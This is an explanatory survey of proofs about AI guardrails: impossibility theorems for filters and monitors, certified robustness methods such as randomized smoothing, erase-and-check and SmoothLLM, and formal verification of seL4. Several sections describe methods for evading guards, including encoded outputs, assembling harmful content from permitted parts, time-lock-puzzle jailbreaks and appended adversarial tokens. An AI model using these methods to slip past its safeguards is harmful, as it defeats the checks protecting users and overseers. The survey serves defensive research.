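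A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still have a low error rate, since the mistakes may all lie among strings that no model will ever produce. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use there is a sound guard with as few false positives as one likes. For example, suppose a finite set of outputs covers 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in that set never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one in at most 0.1% of uses. Such a guard exists even if the policy is undecidable, although someone would still have to find out which outputs in the set are permitted.

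A low average error rate is less reassuring when attackers choose the inputs. Suppose that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, that the attacker succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and that each success does at least $1 million of damage. The expected damage is then at least $1 per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary traffic. This hypothetical example shows why Amer and colleagues want policies to specify a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the adversary it applies to. They also want policies to include the harm from over-blocking, since a guard on a security tool might withhold the method that someone needs to recognise a flaw.

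### NIST and the appeal to Gödel

A different proof received much more publicity. On 9 June 2026, shortly before Anthropic's public dispute with the government over Fable 5, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced it in a news release that urged developers to keep testing and updating their safeguards. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev said in the release that no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The trade press repeated the claim, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

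The proof is in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026. Vassilev treats every guardrail as a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The paper then adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

The argument begins with a large number *n* and the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

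A search program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain the number *n*, and writing down a billion, for instance, takes just 30 bits. For large *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits. If it ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a program shorter than *n* bits, and the statement the checker accepted would be false. So the search never succeeds, and the checker cannot verify any of these infinitely many true statements.

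This reasoning works, provided that a program can list the forbidden prompts. But the unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, not about whether the prompt is forbidden or whether a guard would block it. Vassilev even defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the search only examines prompts that the guardrails already stop. The paper's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow.

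Having only finitely many guardrails is not in itself a weakness, because a single finite rule can cover infinitely many prompts. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for some of them no checker can prove the length of the shortest program that outputs them, but a simple word search still blocks every one.

A guard whose only rule is to block everything is an even simpler counterexample to the public version of the claim. No prompt ever gets past it, but it is useless. To rule out such guards, any true theorem of this kind has to require that the guard also let permitted requests through, as the theorem by Amer and colleagues does.

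Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The theorem is meant to show that there is a true statement the checker cannot verify. But the proof also counts it as a success if the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, because the checker then rightly accepts no proof of it. That case doesn't support the theorem, since the statement is not true.

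The proof of the other case has a problem with the size of the search program, which has to contain the checker. Vassilev counts safety classifiers as checkers, and a classifier with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 128 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) is about four million characters, or 32 million bits, and a program that prints it is hardly longer. Every possible prompt up to that length therefore has a program far shorter than the search program, so the contradiction on which the proof depends never arises. If prompt length is limited, a lookup table of verdicts also exists in principle, as it does for outputs. Vassilev correctly notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt, but that argument is about resources and doesn't need Gödel's theorems.

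Nobody appears to have published a critique or defence of the proof. Amer and colleagues, writing five months after NIST's announcement, do not include the proof among their 67 references.

Vassilev's practical argument is better than the proof. Human language is ambiguous, and the paper's example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", could come from a historian, a student or a thief. NIST recommends that developers constantly search for new bypasses, update their guardrails and prepare to recover from successful attacks, so that finding a bypass takes more resources than attackers have. The record of attacks supports this advice whether or not the theorem holds.

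### Innocent messages with a second meaning

The employee in the merger example could defeat the e-mail filter by agreeing on a code with the cousin beforehand. If "Lovely weather here" means the merger will go ahead and "A bit grey today" means it won't, no filter that reads only the message can distinguish a leak from small talk.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Position* that a guard that judges AI outputs by their meaning must either forbid every output or permit every output. They assume that the model can follow instructions to encode its answer in any reversible way, that the guard sees only the output, and that the user may know how to decode it. They also count an encoded text as forbidden if the user can recover forbidden content from it.

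If some outputs are permitted and others forbidden, there is a code that turns a forbidden output into a permitted one. The permitted output may then be the forbidden one in encoded form, so the guard would have to block it too. Unlike the results about undecidable policies, this proof works when outputs have a maximum length.

The strict result from Glukhov and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption that the guard sees only the output. A user who wants an encoded answer usually has to tell the model which code to use, and a guard that also reads the prompt may detect this. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover checks that combine inputs and outputs, but they argue that encoding instructions can themselves be complicated programs, so the undecidability of program behaviour applies again.

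Their other argument is that a user can assemble something harmful from permitted parts. Someone who wants a malicious program could request its components in separate conversations, or from separate providers, if each component also has ordinary uses. Each answer complies with the policy, and no guard checks the combination. Even a model with only two permitted outputs could leak any secret, because the user could read one as 0 and the other as 1. At eight binary digits per letter, the word "merger" would take 48 messages.

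These attacks have limits too. A user who combines the parts must know which ones to request and how they fit together, and someone who already knows that may not need much help. Leaking information as zeros and ones works only if the model follows the encoding instructions and the input check lets them through. A developer can also search an account's history for suspicious combinations, but can't search the histories that other companies hold.

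*LLM Censorship* (2023), an earlier version of the work, concluded that better language models for detecting forbidden text would not solve the problem, and that developers should treat it as a computer security problem. The later version suggests access controls, which limit what an untrusted user's input can affect, and for some uses a fixed list of approved outputs. Access controls resemble the reference monitor because they restrict what may happen instead of interpreting text.

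### Behaviour that training has made rare

Safety training usually makes a dangerous answer less likely but not impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain conditions a suitable prompt can make such a rare behaviour common again.

They describe the model's text as a mixture of two sources, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before any prompt, the ill-behaved source has a small weight α. When a prompt contains text that the ill-behaved source would be much more likely to write, the model's predictions shift towards that source, much as a reader who sees a few lines of abuse expects more abuse to follow. A number β measures how strongly, on average, each sentence favours the ill-behaved source. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of this many sentences after which the model's average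 behaviour is at most a margin ε better than that of the ill-behaved source at its mildest:

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

Behaviour is scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the logarithms are natural. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If training made the ill-behaved source a million times rarer, the formula would give 3.8, and the attacker would need four. Making the behaviour much rarer barely lengthens the prompt because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

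The values of α and β in this example are within the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, they used a second model, trained to show the unwanted behaviour, as a stand-in for the ill-behaved source. From their estimates, they predicted that about three sentences of its text would make the chat model show the behaviour too, and the observed length was similar. A protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. They also found that β was about five times smaller in a version of the model without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

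The theorem applies to a real model only if the model contains such an ill-behaved source, and the source must remain bad and distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. A small probability of one bad answer is not enough. If developers trained a model so that, after any amount of bad text, it was always at least 50% likely to return to acceptable text, the probability of continued bad behaviour would at least halve with each sentence. No fixed weight α could describe such behaviour, and the theorem would not apply. The experiments support the theory for a small model from 2023 and for behaviours such as expressing hostility to immigration, but they do not establish that current models have the same structure.

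The theorem also covers only the model, so it leaves open whether a separate classifier would flag the prompt or the answer. Wolf and colleagues mention that limiting prompt length could act as a guardrail, although a three-sentence limit would make most models useless.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Undecidability means that no algorithm can solve the problem, however long it runs. In practice, a hosted service also needs a filter that works within a fraction of a second and costs less to run than the model. Cryptographers have long known how to construct problems that one party can solve but another with less time cannot. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) apply these methods to filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

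They use a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create and slow to solve. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n*, picks a starting number, and asks for the result of squaring it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't know the two primes has to do all *t* squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. The creator, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut.

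To illustrate the shortcut with small numbers, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that *n* is 77, and the number 2 is squared ten times. The remainders after division by 77 are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the shortcut saves the creator an enormous amount of computation.

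In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits, so the attacker feeds them to a program that normally uses random digits to compose ordinary-looking prompts. A specially constructed model recovers the digits from the resulting prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, and provably cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

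As with the other theorems, the result does not hold for a filter that blocks everything, so Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. They also assume that the filter is weaker than the model. They argue that anyone with an equally capable and trustworthy filter would have no reason to use the untrusted model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version for a machine-learning conference, adds that companies keep their filters small because large ones are slow and expensive.

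A similar theorem applies to filters that read the model's answers. It holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, because the harm becomes apparent only after someone spends a long time unlocking the answer's contents. The sender and recipient don't need to share a secret, unlike the employee and the cousin, who had agreed on a code.

The main weakness of the argument is its specially constructed model. The 2025 version concedes that the model's behaviour may be "contrived", since no developer would deliberately build a model that looks for puzzles in its prompts. Ball and colleagues answer that an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing inside the model needs one that works for every model, so a single exception is enough to prove their point. This is a good answer for a regulator with no access to the model, but it is less convincing for Anthropic or OpenAI, which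 need a filter for one particular model and can examine its weights and internal activity.

Some evidence suggests that the idea applies beyond the constructed model. Ball and colleagues tested two small open filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and found that encoding the prompts generally let more of them through. They also report that later researchers, inspired by the puzzle, jailbroke models from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. Capable models can often decode text that a weaker filter cannot, and making the model stronger without improving the filter widens that gap.

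The theorem in the 2026 paper shows that external filters much weaker than the models they protect will fail in some cases. It doesn't prove that stronger filters succeed, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that developers must invest at least as many resources in safety as in capability. For a certifier, the theorem implies that testing a much weaker filter from the outside cannot support a guarantee against every attacker. An examiner who can also inspect the model has a better chance of finding what the filter misses.

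### The theorems compared

| Work | Main assumptions | Conclusion | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amer and colleagues, on guards | The model can output every string; the policy is a fixed set of outputs | An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable | Perfect enforcement of an undecidable policy by judging outputs | Outputs of limited length; guards that over-block; low average error |
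| Amer and colleagues, on monitors | The monitor sees every action and can stop it | An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can recognise every forbidden sequence | Perfect control of delivered texts under an undecidable policy | Perfect control of actions on a fixed list |
| Vassilev | A program can list infinitely many forbidden prompts; the checker accepts only true statements with proofs | The checker cannot verify some truths about the length of programs that output those prompts | A checker that verifies every truth about forbidden prompts | Whether any forbidden prompt gets past a guard |
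| Glukhov and colleagues, on encoded outputs | The model can use any reversible code; the guard sees only the output; the user may know the code | The guard must permit every output or none | Reliable judgement of hidden meaning from the output alone | Checks that also read the prompt; limits on what an output can affect |
| Wolf and colleagues | The model contains a distinct source of bad behaviour that persists at any length | A long enough prompt brings the behaviour out | Safety training that only makes such behaviour rarer, as a complete defence | Models without such a source; separate classifiers; short prompts |
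| Ball and colleagues, on input filters | Time-lock puzzles exist; the filter is much weaker than the model and cannot see inside it | For some models, the filter cannot distinguish certain jailbreaks from innocent prompts | A cheap external filter that works for every model | Filters with more computing power or access to the model's internals; whether a given real model is vulnerable |

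## Mathematical guarantees for models and classifiers

The impossibility theorems concern guards in general and do not rule out proofs about a particular guard. For neural networks, such proofs usually establish *certified robustness*, meaning that the network assigns the same label to every input within a stated region. A region can contain far more inputs than anyone could test. The proof's usefulness for a safeguard depends on whether attackers have to stay inside the region.

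### Proving a claim by cases

A neural network is a long calculation. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. In many networks this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

Suppose a small network takes a number *x* and has two ReLU nodes. One receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the result never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. If *x* is 0 or more, the second node outputs 0 and the total is *x*. If *x* is negative, the first node outputs 0 and the total is −*x*. Neither total exceeds 1, so these two cases prove the claim for every number in the range. Testing individual numbers could not prove it, because there are infinitely many.

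Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLU nodes is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in reasonable time. Each extra ReLU node can double the number of cases to check, so a network with *n* of them may have 2ⁿ cases.

The worst case does not always arise in practice. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, splits a node into two cases only when it has to. They used it on 45 networks from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible cases. Reluplex still proved several properties, for example that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

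A quicker method calculates ranges of outputs instead of checking every case. In the tiny network, each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim. If the engineer splits the range of *x* at 0 and repeats the calculation for each half, one node always outputs 0 in each half, so the total is at most 1. The best current tools use refined versions of both steps, calculating bounds and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

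### What current tools can handle

Some of the original questions about the aircraft networks took days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 round of an annual competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition also included larger networks and one set of text classifiers.

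| Networks | Parameters | Task | Result of the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 regions around sentences | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 questions about the advice given | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 images with very slight changes | 123 proved, the rest unsolved |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 images with changes to one or more pixels | All 18 proved |

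The functions a network contains, as well as its number of parameters, affect how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformer task uses networks with only two or three layers, and these networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A guard built on an 8-billion-parameter language model has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

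Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this doesn't remove the problem. One such image classifier labeled about 85% of test images correctly, but the winning tool could certify a correct label for only 60%. The tool ran out of time on another 14%, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

The tools also make mistakes. The organisers marked at least one answer as incorrect, or as lacking a valid counterexample, for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer images, but the proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. Proofs usually treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that this rounding can affect whether a borderline counterexample counts. They hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate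 program can check.

The results for full language models are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, still predicts the same next token after tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. For changes within one small radius, the method verified this for 54% of 50 samples, or 40% with a larger safety factor. These results are not proofs, because the safety factor is chosen based on tests. Other work, such as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), uses samples to estimate how often a model misbehaves.

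### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, exact and range-based methods did not work on networks large enough to classify ordinary photographs well. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certifies a "smoothed" classifier built from the network, rather than the network itself. The method adds random noise to every number in an image, uses the network to classify the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common answer.

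Suppose the network answers "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies of a photo. These copies form a bell-shaped cloud around the photo. If an attacker alters the photo, the cloud moves but keeps its shape. After a small move, the old and new clouds still mostly overlap, and the network gives the same answer to any noisy image in the overlap, whichever photo it came from. So "cat" cannot lose its majority until the cloud's centre has moved some minimum distance.

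That distance comes from the worst case, in which the 1% of other answers all lie in the direction of the attacker's change, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it. In a bell curve, 99% of cases lie below a point 2.33 standard deviations above the centre, so the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. If the attacker moves the centre less than that, more than half of the new cloud is on the "cat" side.

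Cohen and colleagues prove that the verdict cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two converted values are 2.326 and −2.326, and R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

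The radius is a straight-line distance, with each pixel value running from 0 to 1. An attacker who stays within 1.16 could change 100 pixel values by nearly 30 of the usual 255 brightness steps each, or change a single value completely. Nobody can certify a larger radius than the formula gives without knowing more about the network.

Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they certified the correct answer for 49% of test images within a radius of 0.5 and for 12% within a radius of 3.

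Smoothing works with a network of any size, and at the time it was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Range-based tools have since partly caught up, as the VGG-16 result shows.

A certificate of this kind shows that a verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, smoothing may certify a wide region in which it makes the same mistake. Likewise, if a guard passes a dangerous request, a certificate could guarantee that the guard will also pass every nearby version.

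### Why sentences need a different kind of region

A radius suits photographs because a change too small to notice rarely alters what a picture shows. In text, changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as with "The merger is now going ahead" and "The merger is not going ahead". The hint from the earlier example, "Lunch with the Leeds people went very well", shares almost no words with either sentence, but the employee's cousin learns the same thing from it as from the first. A region of small edits therefore includes sentences with the opposite meaning and leaves out sentences with the same meaning.

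Image attacks usually have to be hard to see, which limits how much they can change the image. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that people trying to jailbreak a model have no reason to keep their changes small, since they aren't hiding them from a human reader.

One alternative is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts text. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition use this idea. One recognises people who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the task's creators generated variants with altered characters, words or phrasing, and converted them into lists of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box containing every variant.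 The tools had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

The best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, but in 61% of them they found a point that the classifier misclassifies. Such a point might not correspond to any sentence a person could type. The successful proofs cover only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger model that produces the embeddings. If that model places a new rewording outside the box, the proof does not apply to that rewording.

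The aircraft networks did not have this problem because their inputs were quantities such as speed and course, and engineers could write the safety rules in the same terms. No comparable quantity measures whether a request is harmful. Researchers who want to prove something about a guard therefore have to replace "harmful" with something they can define, and their proofs apply only to that replacement.

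### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' replacement is a harmful request that a filter already recognises, plus a limited number of extra tokens. They were responding to attacks in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it.

The erase-and-check defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20 tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the defence blocks the prompt.

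The proof is that if an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a request that the filter recognises, one of the shortened versions the defence checks is exactly the original request, so the defence blocks the prompt. This holds whichever tokens the attacker chose and however they chose them.

The certified rate is therefore the filter's success rate on plain harmful requests, and measuring it requires no attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, they certified all 120 requests in their test set. When set to guard against additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the Llama 2 and DistilBERT versions correctly passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts.

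The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end of the prompt. For a 30-token prompt, the defence has to check 21 versions if up to 20 extra tokens may come at the end, about 400 if they may form a block anywhere in the prompt, and more than a billion if they may be scattered. Kumar and colleagues tested at most six scattered tokens, which took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt on a powerful graphics chip. Their harmless test prompts averaged about 14 tokens, whereas a 10,000-token document would require nearly 200,000 checks for blocks of up to 20 tokens.

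More checks also mean more false positives, because the filter can wrongly flag any version. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand harmless versions, with independent errors, 21 checks would reject about 2% of harmless prompts and 400 would reject about a third. Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts did fall faster when the defence had to check for blocks anywhere in the prompt.

Some false positives follow from the guarantee itself. If the filter classifies "How do people build a bomb" as harmful, the defence must also block "How do people build a bomb shelter", which is the same request with a short addition. A better filter cannot prevent this, because the theorem covers every addition, including those that make a request harmless.

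The main gap is that the guarantee assumes the attacker does not alter the original request. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several conversations. It also does not cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form, which were 8% of the harmful requests with Llama 2.

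### SmoothLLM and its revised certificate

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts the voting idea from randomized smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on every copy. If most of the replies are refusals, it returns a refusal. The defence relies on the observation that machine-made attack strings often stop working when a few characters are changed.

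The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of the attacker's string have changed. Under that assumption, the probability that the defence works can be calculated from how often random changes alter at least *k* of those characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna (7 billion parameters each). The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero. For one combination of model and attack, the rate after *k* changes was roughly 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. On this curve, about 1.3% of attempts still succeed however many characters change, so no value of *k* satisfies the original assumption.

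Their revised certificate replaces "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". In their example, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%. The curve falls below 5% at six changed characters, so *k* is 6. Suppose the prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the attacker's, and the defence changes 24 at random. About 98% of the time, at least six of those changes fall in the attacker's string. Multiplying by 95% gives a chance of at least 93% that the attack fails on any one copy. By the same formula, a majority vote over three copies stops the attack about 98.6% of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using ten copies.

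The formula is correct if the 5% applies to each attack separately, but the measured rates are averages over many attacks. Suppose 19 attack strings in 20 always fail after six changes and the twentieth always works. The average success rate is 5%, but no number of copies stops the twentieth string, because voting only helps against attacks that survive the random changes by luck. An attacker who finds that string can keep using it.

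The revised certificate is more realistic than the original but applies to a narrower class of attacks. It covers attacks that resemble the ones Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured, on the models they tested, by an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes. They found that an attack written in ordinary language survived more changes than the machine-made strings did, so the same 5% would require a larger *k*. Against a new kind of attack, the defender has no measured curve and so no value for ε. The defence also multiplies the computation for every request by the number of copies, and harmless users get answers to versions of their prompts with typing errors added.

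### Drawing a region around known harmful prompts

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) define harm by example. They trained their own guards to detect toxic language, starting from three language models: BERT, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Each guard converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, its *representation*. The last layer multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the guard blocks the prompt.

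Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through each guard and drew a box around the resulting representations. They then calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box, which is easy because the last layer is simple. Each number in the list adds least to the score at the bottom of its range if its weight is positive and at the top if its weight is negative. For example, if two numbers range from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2, with weights 2 and −1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the guard blocks everything in the box.

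None of the guards passed, whether Kezins and colleagues used one large box or several small ones. They call the failures "safety holes", but a point in a box may not represent any real prompt, and the method cannot turn a point back into text.

The better evidence came from ordinary testing. When Kezins and colleagues ran the guards on the prompts they had used to build the boxes, some known toxic prompts scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box that contains such a prompt cannot pass. The guards therefore do miss some toxic prompts, but running the 10,000 prompts through them would have revealed this without any proof. This weakens the paper's claim to have found failures that testing misses.

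They also described the toxic prompts as bell-shaped clouds and calculated what share of each cloud the guard would block. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, this coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Coverage is a poor measure of a guard's quality, since GPT-2 was the least accurate on 200 test prompts and Llama the most. It also measures only the chance of blocking a prompt drawn at random from the cloud, whereas an attacker can keep looking for the uncovered part.

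Lowering the threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100%, but BERT then blocked 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts, up from 6.

The certified region would have had large gaps even if every guard had passed. For Llama, a box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of new toxic prompts, so most of what an attacker might send would fall outside it. Kinds of harm absent from the examples, such as help with weapons, have no region at all. The proof also covers only the last layer, not how the rest of the model converts a disguised request into numbers. If a disguise moves the representation out of the box, the guarantee no longer applies.

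### The case for narrow proofs

People who work on certified defences know that the regions their proofs cover are small. They argue for proofs because many defences without them looked strong until someone attacked them in a new way. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a "cat-and-mouse game" that a proof can end for the attacks it covers. Kezins and colleagues argue similarly that the claimed strength of the classifiers guarding commercial models rests entirely on the attacks that testers happened to try.

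Some early defences against added strings looked for gibberish and failed when attackers learned to generate additions that read like normal text. The theorem behind erase-and-check covers both gibberish and readable additions up to its length limit, because it does not depend on what the added tokens look like. A developer who used it would not have to retest it against every new program that searches for such strings. This is useful because a program can produce unlimited numbers of them with little human effort.

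How much security this adds depends on the attacks that remain. Under the Common Criteria, an evaluator who finds an easy attack will fail a product, however many difficult ones its maker has ruled out. If an attacker can get the same answer by rewording the request for ten minutes, a proof about added tokens hardly changes the product's resistance. If rewording takes an expert several weeks, perhaps because another classifier detects reworded requests well, ruling out the easy automated attack makes a large difference.

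A narrow proof also requires an exact claim. For erase-and-check with Llama 2, the forbidden behaviour is a set of 520 requests, and the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end. The claim allows the filter to miss 8% of those requests and block about 3% of harmless prompts. New attack programs do not make this claim out of date, but retraining the filter does, because both error rates must then be measured again.

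## Formal proofs about the software around a model

Much of a safeguard is ordinary software, such as the program that sends every request to a classifier or the one that carries out an AI agent's actions. Engineers can specify exactly what such a program should do, which nobody can do for a guard that has to recognise harm. They can then try to prove that the program meets that specification for every possible input, not only for inputs close to known ones.

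### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a flaw in it can defeat every other protection on the computer. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that this code does only what its specification allows.

They wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do, and a more detailed design. They proved that the C code does only what the design allows, and that the design does only what the specification allows. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The proof means that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and that no malformed request from another program can subvert it.

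This claim is stronger than a Common Criteria certificate because, if its assumptions hold, it applies no matter how much time or skill the attacker has. The seL4 project publishes those assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Subject | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines written directly for the processor are correct |
| Hardware | It works as described, and nobody has tampered with it |
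| Hardware management | The code that manages caches and address translation is correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state |
| Virtual memory | The engineers found all the conditions for the kernel's own use of memory, which the proof checker cannot confirm |
| Direct memory access | No device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory on its own |
| Side channels (secrecy proof only) | The hardware model includes every route by which information can leak |

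The seL4 project says that the last assumption is false. Its secrecy proof covers information that one program could leave for another in the kernel's memory, but not information that leaks through how long an operation takes. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the work took place, stated this limit when it presented the result. The TPM-Fail researchers recovered secret keys from a certified chip through this kind of leak, by timing its replies.

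In 2009 the proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, was correct. On some processors that assumption is no longer needed, because an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output. Other assumptions can't be eliminated. For example, the proof no longer applies to the machine if a cosmic ray changes a number in memory, and the project concedes that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". seL4's overview of its proofs also points out that a user may expect something that none of the proved properties covers.

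The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and most of the rest went into reusable tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel correct would take only 6 person-years. They also noted that, by a common rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, EAL6 certification of seL4 would have cost $87 million and given much less assurance. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and a port to another processor.

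Changes that affected the whole kernel took a lot of work to verify. One simple new operation took a day to build and less than a week to verify, but a set of larger features took several months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. With that much work per change, nobody could have re-proved a safeguard that its developer redesigned every month.

### Bugs where the proof stops

Verified software has bugs, and two studies looked for them systematically. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If two versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

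The compiler CompCert comes with a computer-checked proof that its translation preserves what a program does. Six of the errors found in CompCert were in its front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover at the time. One of these made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two further bugs came from the mathematical description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert generated invalid instructions that the next program in the chain rejected.

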